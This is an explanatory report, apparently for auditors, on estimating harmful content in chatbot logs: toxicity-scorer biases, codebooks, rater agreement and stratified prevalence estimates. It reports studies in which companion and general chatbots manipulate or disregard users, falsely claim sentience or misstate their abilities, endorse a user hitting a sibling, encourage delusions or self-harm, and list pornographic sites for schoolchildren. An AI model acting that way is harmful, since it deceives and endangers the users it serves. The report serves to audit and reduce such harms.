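The directions are probably opposite because people write differently on the two sites. Many of the tweets contained swearing, and the context often showed that it was friendly. Wikipedia comments are more formal and very few look toxic at first sight, so context is more likely to reveal sarcasm than to excuse bad language. In a chat log, users' messages may be more like the tweets and chatbot replies more like the Wikipedia comments. If so, auditors who leave out the context will tend to overcount toxic users and undercount harmful replies.

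Context did not improve the classifiers that Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested on Wikipedia comments, but it clearly helped in DiaSafety. This is probably because context changed very few of the Wikipedia labels, whereas Sun and colleagues had collected thousands of replies for DiaSafety in which it mattered.

### Swearing, quotation and counterspeech

The same experiments help explain the false alarms. Menini and colleagues measured how strongly the abusive label was associated with swear words, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.77 when people saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the conversation, so people who lack context rely more on swearing as a sign of abuse. Perspective's original raters also judged comments without context, so they must have labelled some friendly swearing in its training data as toxic. A pleased user who writes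 "holy shit, that worked" to a chatbot may therefore get a high toxicity score.

Quoted abuse is likely to be a bigger problem in chat logs than on social media, because people often paste text into a chatbot and ask for help with it. A user might paste a threatening message from a former partner and ask whether to go to the police. Perspective scores the threat as if the user had made it. If the chatbot repeats the threat while explaining the law, its reply may get a high score too. Requests to translate, summarise or moderate offensive text cause the same problem. An auditor who finds a cluster of high scores should therefore check whether the flagged passages are quoted before attributing them to the user or the chatbot.

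Counterspeech, which challenges hatred, often has to repeat the words it objects to. "Calling immigrants vermin is disgusting" contains most of the words in the insult it condemns. Hartmann and colleagues report in their 2026 review that scorers label such statements hateful, citing Gligorić and colleagues (2024). This matters when auditing chatbots because a good reply to a hateful message may be counterspeech, so a chatbot that names the prejudice and rejects it can get a higher score than one that politely agrees.

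The scores for reclaimed slurs can be wrong for a similar reason. Members of a minority sometimes use a word for themselves that would be an insult from anyone else, and the scorer has no information about who is writing. Chat logs rarely contain this information either, so a human reader may have to infer it from earlier turns or leave the message uncategorised.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. All five flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs. They also missed implicit hate speech, which attacks a group without slurs and often without naming it. One test sentence was the claim that people's worth is directly related to the amount of melanin in their skin. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did only slightly better than the others, so an auditor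 who replaces Perspective with another commercial service should expect the same kinds of error.

### Identity terms and dialect

In an early evaluation of Perspective, Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The word "gay" appears in many insults, and if most of the training comments that contain it are abusive, a model can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw tried to correct the problem, but later studies found similar errors.

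In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) changed one word at a time to measure the effect on the score. "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17, while "You are a Tamilian!", which refers to people from southern India, scored 0.74. In a prayer for people who are suffering, replacing "people" with "muslims" raised the score from 0.36 to 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, changing one harmless word would reclassify either sentence from non-toxic to toxic.

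To find such words, Ghosh and colleagues collected 73 million tweets from seven countries and looked for terms that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They inserted each term into 33 template sentences ranging from friendly to hostile. For India, terms such as "muslim" and "feminist" had their largest effect on sentences in the middle of the range, where many auditors set their thresholds. Raters in India found these terms no more offensive than terms that hardly changed the scores. Raters in Nigeria did find the terms that most affected mid-range sentences more offensive, so outsiders cannot always tell which of these effects are mistakes.

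Studies disagree about how systematically moderation tools over-flag text about particular groups. According to *Lost in Moderation*, an earlier set of tests, HateCheck, found that Perspective sometimes flagged too much text about particular groups but had no systematic bias against any of them. *Lost in Moderation* itself concludes that commercial services often rely on identity terms and flag too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. HateCheck did not cover implicit hate or dialects, and its finding on Perspective rested partly on a comparison with academic models that did worse. *Lost in Moderation* used four datasets, so its evidence is broader.

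Perspective also flags African-American English disproportionately, according to Hartmann and colleagues, who cite Sap and colleagues (2019). Some words that are neutral or affectionate in this dialect sound rude to other speakers. Raters who did not know the dialect may have labelled comments containing these words toxic, or the training comments may have included too little friendly text in it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that nobody outside Jigsaw can determine the cause, because the company did not document who the raters were.

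Such errors can make one group of users look worse than another. Suppose 2% of the messages from each of two groups are toxic and the scorer catches half of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the first group's harmless messages and 3% of the second's, the flag rates will be 2.0% and 3.9%. The second group will appear almost twice as toxic, although both send toxic messages at the same rate. Changing the threshold for everyone is unlikely to remove the difference.

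False alarms and missed attacks can also cancel out in the flag rate. If a scorer flags harmless messages about a minority and misses veiled attacks on it, the flag rate for messages about that minority may be close to the true rate of harm even though most of the flags are wrong. An auditor can look for false alarms by taking harmless messages from the log, replacing each identity term with a neutral word and comparing the scores, much as Ghosh and colleagues did. Finding the veiled attacks still requires people to read low-scoring messages.

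### Errors in other languages

Perspective gave German text much higher scores than similar text in other languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, compared random tweets from several European countries and found a median score of 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. People in German-speaking countries might have been ruder, so the researchers also translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations.

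Machine translation can soften language by dropping slang or swear words, which would lower the English scores. To check for this, Nogara and colleagues translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and found that the German versions again scored higher. They found the same difference in summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both German and English, although such text is hardly ever toxic.

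The distribution of the scores suggests a fault in the model. In most languages, any exact score is rare, but in German-speaking countries a few exact values accounted for more than 10% of all scores. The researchers could not link these values to particular words or to letters such as "ä" and "ö". Wikipedia texts in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese did not show the same pattern. Perspective may still detect toxicity poorly in Chinese, since it can miss a great deal, as it did with Comment Robert's jokes.

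The median German score was still far below any usual threshold, but the effect on flag rates was large. In a sample of 10,000 vaccine tweets, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Translation may explain some of this gap, because losing a swear word matters most for the highest-scoring tweets. Nogara and colleagues also report that the difference between the two versions grew with the German score. They calculated the difference from the German score, so part of that relationship is automatic, and it is weak evidence that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets.

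Perspective can also score harmful messages too low when they contain unfamiliar words. Ghosh and colleagues put a strong Hindi insult, spelled in Latin letters, into a short English sentence, which scored 0.10. With the equivalent English insult, the sentence scored 0.97. A slur that Indian users coined for journalists scored 0.18, while a version that gave its meaning in ordinary English scored 0.71. Perspective began using its byte-based model later that year, so these exact scores may have changed. The problem remains for any scorer trained on few examples of text that mixes two languages, as many people in India do when they write online.

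Such errors make a single threshold unreliable for a multilingual chatbot. If a company's share of German users rises from 5% to 20%, its overall flag rate may rise even though nobody has become ruder. The rate may hardly change when the company gains users who insult the chatbot in romanised Hindi. An auditor should report each language separately and check the threshold against human labels in that language. Translating everything into English first would avoid the inflated German scores but introduce translation errors.

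### How far social media findings apply to chat logs

Most of this evidence comes from tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia comments. A sentence about Muslims that gets too high a score as a tweet will get the same score in a chat log if the model version is the same, but such sentences may be more or less common in chat logs.

False alarms were rare in ToxicChat at a threshold of 0.7, but all of its messages were in English and came from people trying out a new chatbot. A service where people discuss their identity, paste in abusive messages or write in German could have many more false alarms.

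The German bias is the finding most likely to apply to chatbot replies, because Nogara and colleagues found it not only in tweets but also in Wikipedia summaries, which are fairly similar to a chatbot's explanation of a topic. The findings on African-American English are less certain to carry over, because people may write to a chatbot differently from how they write to friends, and there is little evidence on how the API scores the dialect in chat logs.

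Long conversations remain largely untested. Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed their raters only the previous comment as context, partly because raters who were given more of the discussion tended to ignore it. But a harmful pattern, such as growing encouragement of a delusion, may become visible only over dozens of turns.

An error that is common on social media can also be absent from chatbot conversations. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that an LLM labeler wrongly flagged comments containing "you" on news sites, Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but not in chatbot dialogues. Auditors therefore need to check their own logs for both kinds of error, using human labels for user messages and chatbot replies in each language.

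## How do people read and categorise the messages?

Auditors judge a scorer against people's labels, but people also make mistakes when labelling. They get tired, misread instructions and draw the line between rude and harmful in different places. An auditor can limit these errors with a clear codebook and estimate their size by having several people label the same messages.

### Writing the codebook

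A codebook is a list of harm categories, with a definition and examples for each. Auditors can write one deductively, by adopting published categories, or inductively, by reading messages and naming the problems they find. Published categories make studies easier to compare, but they may omit harms specific to the log. Categories drawn from the log fit it better, but they depend on which messages the auditor read.

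Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, used both methods to categorise harmful behaviour by the companion chatbot Replika. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots on Reddit and drew 2,000 at random. Two researchers first labelled 400 excerpts independently, using categories from existing lists of AI harms, such as financial loss and loss of agency. These categories fitted badly because they described the consequences of harm, which a short excerpt rarely shows, and did not cover a chatbot ignoring the user's feelings or claiming to be seeing someone else.

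The team rewrote the codebook around what the chatbot did, and borrowed categories such as manipulation and infidelity from research on human relationships. This gave them 12 categories, and further labelling added a thirteenth. The two researchers then labelled 400 new excerpts and agreed well enough to divide the remaining 1,200 between them. The 400 excerpts needed no new categories, a point researchers call saturation. Saturation applies only to the kind of log studied, so a codebook that is complete for Replika may lack categories for a homework chatbot.

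Defining a category takes more work than naming it. Moore and colleagues' codebook entry for users' suicidal thoughts covers explicit present or future intentions to die or to injure oneself. It excludes past intentions and figures of speech such as "I died laughing", and one of its counterexamples is a song lyric about hanging. Under the codebook, labelers should also ignore text that the user and chatbot did not address to each other, such as an email the user pasted in. This rule keeps labelers from attributing somebody else's threat to the user, which may happen when Perspective scores the text.

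### Labelling independently

At least two people should label the same messages independently, because one person's labels don't show how strict that person is. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a study of how to make language models safer, three of the researchers checked 76 replies that an automated judge had classed as unsafe. One relabelled five as safe, and another relabelled 15.

The readers then have to settle their disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by asking a more experienced person to decide. Discussion corrects careless mistakes, but the more confident reader may win because of that confidence. The auditor should keep the original labels to measure how often the readers agreed before discussion, since their labels will all match once they have talked until they agree.

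Readers should not see the scores. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers, most of whom assigned themes to quotations from community discussions about COVID-19 vaccination. Some workers saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested and could accept or ignore them. The workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without the suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them.

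GPT-4's suggested labels also changed the findings. Workers who saw them found the theme of basing decisions on data in 19 quotations, compared with 4 for workers who did not. Those who saw the suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against these workers' labels, its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Labelling harm is a different task, and a score may sway readers less than a suggested label does. Still, an auditor who shows readers the scores risks overestimating the scorer's precision in the same way.

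Auditors should mix flagged and unflagged messages and shuffle them, because hiding the score is not enough if readers know that every message they see was flagged.

Readers also need enough of the conversation to understand a message, as Comment Robert's jokes show. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compares people's judgements of 10,000 online posts with and without the previous post. Seeing the previous post usually made no difference, and where it did, it mostly made the post seem less toxic.

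To make sure that crowd workers read the previous comment, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked them whether it was more, less or equally toxic.

Some categories depend on how the user reacts to a message. Zhang and colleagues count many of Replika's sexual remarks as misconduct only if the user objects, so a reader who sees the remark alone cannot apply the category. But a reader who has seen that the user was upset may be quicker to find fault with the chatbot. One solution is to have readers label the message after seeing only the preceding turns, then show them the reaction and let them record a second label.

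### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two readers independently label the same 1,000 messages:

| | Second reader says harmful | Second reader says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader says harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| First reader says harmless | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two readers agree on 960 messages, or 96%, but nearly all of these are messages that both call harmless. Of the 50 messages the first reader calls harmful, the second agrees on only 30.

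Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by labelling at random, each at their own rate. Here each reader calls 5% of messages harmful. By chance they would both say "harmful" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of messages and both say "harmless" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

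which gives (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These two readers got 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

When harm is rare, raw agreement overstates how reliably readers identify it, because they would agree on most messages by chance. If each reader had called 50 messages harmful, with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 90% of the messages, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. If each had called half the messages harmful, 96% agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.92.

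There is no universal threshold for an acceptable kappa. Zhang and colleagues regard 0.67 as acceptable, while Moore and colleagues describe values around 0.6 as moderate to substantial. A high kappa also doesn't mean the readers are right, since two people with the same misconception will agree.

For rare categories, kappa may depend on a handful of messages. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa above 0.67 for every category in their second batch of 400 excerpts. They found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, so a batch of 400 would contain about 90 harmful ones spread over 13 categories. Only about three would involve self-harm, so changing one label could considerably alter that category's kappa.

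### A codebook for delusional conversations

Moore and colleagues developed a codebook to categorise the messages in their 19 participants' logs. Five members of the team read the first three logs in full and samples of the rest. They combined what they found with clinical descriptions of delusions, and a psychiatrist helped refine the result. Their first draft had 53 categories, which they call codes. After three rounds of trial labelling, they had 28 codes, 18 for chatbot messages and 10 for user messages.

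A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied the codes to the full logs. For each code, it received the definition, some examples, the message to be scored and the three messages before it. It then gave the message a score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most codes, but required at least 9 for codes about suicide and violence and a few others.

The researchers then tested the model on 560 messages, 20 for each code. Three members of the team labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. The model's kappa with the majority label was 0.566. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people, was 0.613 among the three team members. By these figures, the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another.

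Half of the 560 messages were ones the model had marked as matches, and the team drew the other half at random. In the random half, the model's kappa was 0.448 and the readers' was 0.555. Both were lower still in the marked half. The combined kappas are higher than those for either half because most marked messages were matches and most random ones were not, so telling the two groups apart already produced a good deal of agreement.

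In the random half, the model found 49 matches and the readers found 25. The model's rates may therefore be about twice as high as the readers' would have been, although 25 matches are too few for a precise estimate. The error also varies greatly from code to code, as this selection shows:

| Code | Average share of that side's messages | Model's matches that readers confirmed | Kappa, model and readers | Kappa among readers |
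|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
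| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | Under 0.1% | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The finding on sentience is among the most reliable, because the model and the readers nearly always agreed about it. The 37.5% figure for grand significance is much less reliable and is probably too high. Even the readers hardly agreed on what counted as grand significance, which suggests the definition needs more work.

The finding that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases after users disclosed suicidal thoughts is also uncertain. Two researchers checked every disclosure by hand, but the team does not report checking the chatbots' replies this way. In the test, the readers confirmed only three of the model's ten matches for that code.

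Some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes by the readers. When the team reviewed a sample of disagreements, they found a message in which the chatbot probably misrepresented its abilities, although two of the three readers had said it did not. In another case, all three readers had rejected a match that the team later thought might be correct.

The percentages in the table are averages across participants, so each person counts equally. If all messages were pooled instead, one participant, whose log contains 121,415 messages, would account for almost a third of the result. The choice matters most for romantic interest, which the model detected in 45,086 chatbot messages. If chatbots wrote half of all messages, that is about 23% of chatbot messages, but the average across participants was 9.1%.

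Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at a similar point. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or the most attached users may talk longer and write more of these messages. The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so these rates don't describe chatbot users in general.

Most of the codes describe things that a toxicity score would not detect. A chatbot can use warm language while claiming to be conscious, dismissing evidence against a delusion or telling users that nobody else understands them. Perspective's threat attribute might detect some of the users' violent statements, and its experimental flirtation attribute might detect some of the romantic messages, but Perspective has no attributes for the other codes.

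A message can match a code without being harmful. Some codes record good behaviour, such as discouraging suicide, and "You're on the right track" counts as encouragement whether or not the user's plan is realistic. An auditor who uses this codebook still has to decide which matches are harmful.

### Companion chatbots and schoolchildren

After finishing their codebook, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o apply it to the remaining Replika excerpts. The table shows the categories of harmful behaviour they found.

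| Category | Share of harmful instances | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct, physical aggression, antisocial acts |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Wrong facts, false claims about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, biased opinions |
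| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of either |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or claiming to |

Relational transgressions and false information make up nearly 45% of the instances, and Perspective has no attribute for either. In one example of disregard, a user said that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika answered that it was Monday and time to go back to work. The reply contains no rude words, but it made the user angry.

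A single category can cover very different degrees of harm. False information, for example, includes both Replika's claim that the French Open is a golf tournament and advice that could injure someone. An auditor who uses this scheme should therefore record severity separately.

GPT-4o's kappa with the researchers was 0.66 on the 2,000 excerpts they had labelled. The researchers found harm in 22.7% of those excerpts, while the published figure for the full set, mostly labelled by GPT-4o, is 29.3%. The 2,000 were a random sample, so the gap is too large to be chance, and GPT-4o probably labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than the researchers did. The excerpts are conversations that users chose to post, so neither percentage describes ordinary use of Replika.

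Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role in the harm by who started it and how directly the chatbot took part. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) summarises the four roles. A perpetrator causes harm directly, an instigator encourages the user to cause it, a facilitator provides the means, and an enabler supports something harmful that the user began. Replika acted as an enabler when a user asked whether it was all right to hit their brother with a belt and it said it was fine with that. Recording the role helps an operator decide what to fix, because a chatbot that starts the abuse has a different fault from one that agrees too easily.

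Children's conversations need different definitions. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) analysed 282 prompts from one school science class and 26,525 from a chatbot that several teachers used. They found sexual questions, racial slurs, swearing at the chatbot, and questions about illegal acts such as stabbing another student or picking a teacher's pocket. Students often asked how to do such things legally, which suggests they knew the acts were crimes.

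Wording was again an unreliable sign of harm. One student complimented the chatbot using a strong swear word, and it thanked them. Another asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A toxicity scorer might well flag the compliment and miss the question, which is the message an adult should see. In another case, the chatbot politely supplied a list of pornographic websites.

Khoo and colleagues combined these findings with existing work on child safety to define six categories: danger, sexual content, profanities, hateful content, self-harm and substance use. They adapted the definitions to children, so even explaining a vulgar word can count as harmful. A question about how to kiss could count as sexual content if a 12-year-old asks it, but would hardly concern an auditor if an adult did. They do not report how many prompts fell into each category, so their analysis shows what kinds of problem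 occur in school logs but not how common they are. They also do not report how well different readers agreed.

### Choosing between category schemes

The next table compares the three codebooks with Perspective's attributes and with the categories of OpenAI's Moderation API, as Khoo and colleagues list them.

| Content | Perspective | OpenAI's categories | Replika codebook | Delusion codebook | Children's categories |
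|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Violence | Threats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Experimental | Yes | Mainly if unwanted | Romantic interest only | Yes |
| Encouraging self-harm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False information | No | No | Yes | Delusions and the chatbot's abilities | No |
| Ignoring or manipulating the user | No | No | Yes | Claims of a unique bond | No |
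| Exaggerated praise | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Moderation categories are closer than Perspective's attributes to what most people mean by harmful content, and they are a sensible starting point for a general chatbot. But they describe what a message is about, while many harms particular to chatbots come from how the chatbot treats the user. An auditor who used only these categories on a companion app would miss most relational transgressions.

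Starting with a short published list of categories is more practical than trying to include every possible one, because readers have to remember the definitions and a longer list leaves fewer examples in each category. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Khoo and colleagues cite, describes more than 1,000 risks, far more than anyone could apply to a message. After choosing a list, the auditor can read a few hundred messages from the log, add categories for harms that do not fit, and merge any categories that readers keep confusing.

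### When disagreement is not a mistake

Low agreement can result from careless readers or a vague codebook, but people who understand a message perfectly can also disagree about whether it is harmful. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to measure such differences in *DICES Dataset*. They took 350 conversations of at most five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited 123 people in the United States from different age and ethnic groups, each of whom rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation.

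The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. The other 104 each answered 16 questions per conversation, and a "yes" to any of them marked the conversation as unsafe. Of their 36,400 judgements, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. This made the expert rate of unsafe conversations 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's. The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary log, because these conversations were deliberately provocative, but an auditor should always report whose judgement decided what counted as unsafe.

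A majority vote among only a few readers can depend on luck. If 40% of people would call a reply harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen readers would call it harmful about 35% of the time. The share of readers who call a reply harmful is more informative than the majority label, provided there are enough readers to estimate it.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons why raters disagree, each with its own remedy. Some raters misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's message when they should judge only the reply, and they need better training. Sometimes the rules are ambiguous, and the auditor has to clarify them. Raters may also hold different values, in which case the auditor has to decide whose view should count.

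To find out which reason applied, Oesterling and colleagues trained a small model to predict each rater's decisions from simple facts about the text, such as whether the chatbot changed the subject. They then examined the rules the model had learned. On the DICES conversations, some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging something offensive, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the instructions did not settle either case.

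Other differences followed age or education. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to talking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which raters with less education considered safe. For most groups, the method found conversations that the group judged unsafe but the overall majority judged safe, so a majority label omits the group's objections.

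The method shows what raters objected to but not why, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused the differences. They also point out that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate, because making a vague rule precise often means choosing between values.

Recruiting some readers from the groups that use the chatbot is safer than asking a narrow group of readers to imagine how others would judge. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate what share of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared the estimates with what members of those groups had said. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were worse when people judged on behalf of a group they did not belong to.

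### The cost to readers and users

Careful labelling takes time. The median DICES rating took about two minutes, so 350 conversations would take one person nearly 12 hours.

Reading the messages can also be distressing. Two members of Moore and colleagues' team read all 214 messages that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. One participant in the study had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, as in ToxicChat, the researchers labelled the messages themselves and knew beforehand how sensitive the material was. Hired readers may not know this unless someone tells them, and they may find it harder to refuse the work.

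How an auditor selects messages affects how much disturbing material each reader sees. In the invented log from the first section, 5% of all messages are harmful, compared with 67% of the flagged ones. Mixing in unflagged messages gives readers some relief and also helps to hide the scores. Auditors should also warn readers about the content, let them skip messages, limit the hours they spend on the worst categories and offer support afterwards. If the log is recent, readers need to know before they start whom to tell when a user appears to be in danger.

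Reading the logs also intrudes on users' privacy, because strangers see things that users may have told nobody else. Moore and colleagues used Presidio to find personal details and replaced them with invented ones. They have published their codebook but will not release the full logs. Removing names may not be enough to hide the identity of someone with an unusual story, particularly since some participants had already appeared in the press.

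Quotations carry a similar risk. Someone could search for an exact quotation and find the Reddit post it came from, so Zhang and colleagues altered their examples while keeping the meaning. Readers of the study can't check the original wording, but the changes are reasonable because they protect people who posted screenshots without expecting researchers to study them.

Stronger privacy can also limit what an audit finds. The school logs that Khoo and colleagues analysed contained no student identifiers. This protected the children, but it meant the researchers could not tell how many students had used the chatbot, or whether the worst questions came from many children or a few. An auditor can often avoid this problem by replacing each user's name with a random code before anyone reads the log, and keeping the key away from the readers.

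## How can a rate of harm be estimated from many scores and few human labels?

An auditor can estimate how much of a log is harmful by combining the scores with human labels for some of its messages. This only works if the labelled messages include some that the scorer did not flag.

### What flagged messages leave out

In the invented log of 1,000 messages from the first section, an auditor who reads only the 30 flagged messages finds 20 harmful, a precision of 67%. If the scorer missed 30 harmful messages, prevalence is 5% and recall is 40%. If it missed 300, prevalence is 32% and recall is about 6%. The auditor can't tell which is true from the flagged messages, because they are the same in both cases.

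Multiplying the flag rate by precision removes the false flags. In this log it gives 2%, the lowest the prevalence can be. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of users' hostility towards chatbots, adjusts its rates in this way. The researchers flagged user turns with a word list and had an LLM labeler check a sample of the flags. About 40% were correct overall, but only 1.3% were correct in the hate category. The adjusted rates still leave out hostile messages that contain none of the listed words, so the researchers tested recall separately.

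### Correcting the flag rate for the scorer's errors

Some flags fall on harmful messages and others on harmless ones. If the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the scorer flags, then

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM labelers. In the invented log, the scorer flagged 10 of 950 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 1.05%. The formula gives (3% − 1.05%) ÷ (40% − 1.05%), or 5%, the true prevalence.

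The correction works well when the scorer flags harmful messages much more often than harmless ones. When the two rates are close, the formula divides by a number near zero, which magnifies small errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. On ToxicChat, Perspective's recall at a threshold of 0.7 was 2.7% and its false-positive rate was about 0.02%, so dividing by the difference multiplies any error in the flag rate by 37. HateBERT did worse, flagging about 88% of the harmless messages and 77% of the toxic ones.

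Rare harm is hard to estimate even with a decent scorer. Suppose an auditor measures a false-positive rate of 1% on a small sample, but the scorer flags only 0.8% of the whole log. Correcting for false positives then gives a negative prevalence, a problem that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes for medical tests. Confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), a study of antibody surveys, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time when 1% of people had antibodies and the test wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

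The formula also requires the recall and false-positive rate that apply to the log being studied. Borrowing them from a published test is risky. ToxicChat's figures, for example, gave an implausible 28% for WildChat. Even if ToxicChat's recall did apply to WildChat, the sampling error in that recall alone would allow an estimate anywhere from about 16% to 60%.

If a scorer flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate of harm, because the formula gives zero or less whatever that rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker for AI agents that handle transactions, which raised no flags in one batch of conversations. The study concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That is right for a scorer with low or unknown recall, such as Perspective on most chat logs, but if recall on the log is known to be high, a flag rate near zero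 means that harm is rare.

### A worked example with three score bands

Labelling messages from the log itself, including low-scoring ones, is usually safer. For example, an auditor could divide a log of 100,000 chatbot replies into three bands by score and have people label a random sample from each band.

| Score | Replies | Read | Judged harmful | Estimated harmful replies in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
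| 0.7 or above | 500 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 375 |
| From 0.3 to just under 0.7 | 4,500 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 450 |
| Below 0.3 | 95,000 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 185 | 1,775 |

Each estimate is the number of replies in the band multiplied by the share that people judged harmful. The estimates add up to 1,775 harmful replies, or 1.8% of the log. A threshold of 0.7 has a precision of 75% but catches only 375 of the 1,775, a recall of 21%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would raise recall to 46% and cut precision to 16.5%.

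The auditor has to weight the bands by size before calculating any figure for the whole log. People judged 18.5% of the 1,000 labelled replies harmful, ten times the estimated prevalence, because the sample contains a far larger share of high-scoring replies than the log does. The same imbalance distorts recall, which appears to be 81% because 150 of the 185 harmful replies in the sample scored 0.7 or more. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against taking such figures directly from a sample chosen by score.

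To find how uncertain the total is, the auditor adds up the variance from each band:

variance = Σ (replies in band)² × share harmful × (1 − share harmful) ÷ replies read

The high band contributes about 230 to the variance, the middle band 6,100 and the low band 178,700. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 430, and 1.96 times that is 843. The 95% interval therefore runs from 932 to 2,618 harmful replies, or about 0.9% to 2.6% of the log. Recall is just as uncertain, between about 14% and 40%.

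The low band accounts for 97% of the variance in the estimate, because each harmful reply found there represents 190 in the log. If people had found six instead of five, the estimated total would have been 190 higher. Reading 1,500 more low-scoring replies would nearly halve the width of the interval, while reading the 300 remaining high-scoring ones would narrow it by about one reply.

Five harmful replies are also rather few for this formula, which assumes that the error is the same size above and below the estimate. An exact calculation for 5 out of 500 gives a range of 0.3% to 2.3% for the low band, which would move the range for the whole log to roughly 1.1% to 3.0%.

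A plain random sample of 1,000 replies would have estimated the prevalence about as well, with an interval of about 0.8 percentage points either way. But it would have contained only about five replies scoring 0.7 or more, too few to measure precision. In this example, the auditor used half of the labels to learn how the scorer performs.

An auditor who cares mainly about prevalence can divide the labels among the bands differently. Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934, makes the number of replies read in each band proportional to the band's size multiplied by the square root of share harmful × (1 − share harmful). Here that means reading about 20 high-scoring replies, 120 in the middle and 860 low-scoring ones, which narrows the interval to 1.1%–2.5%. The auditor needs rough estimates of the shares beforehand, usually from a small pilot. Wu and Resnick recommend choosing the sample by score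 when harm is rare, but they note that a scorer adds little beyond this gain in efficiency for a single estimate of a single log.

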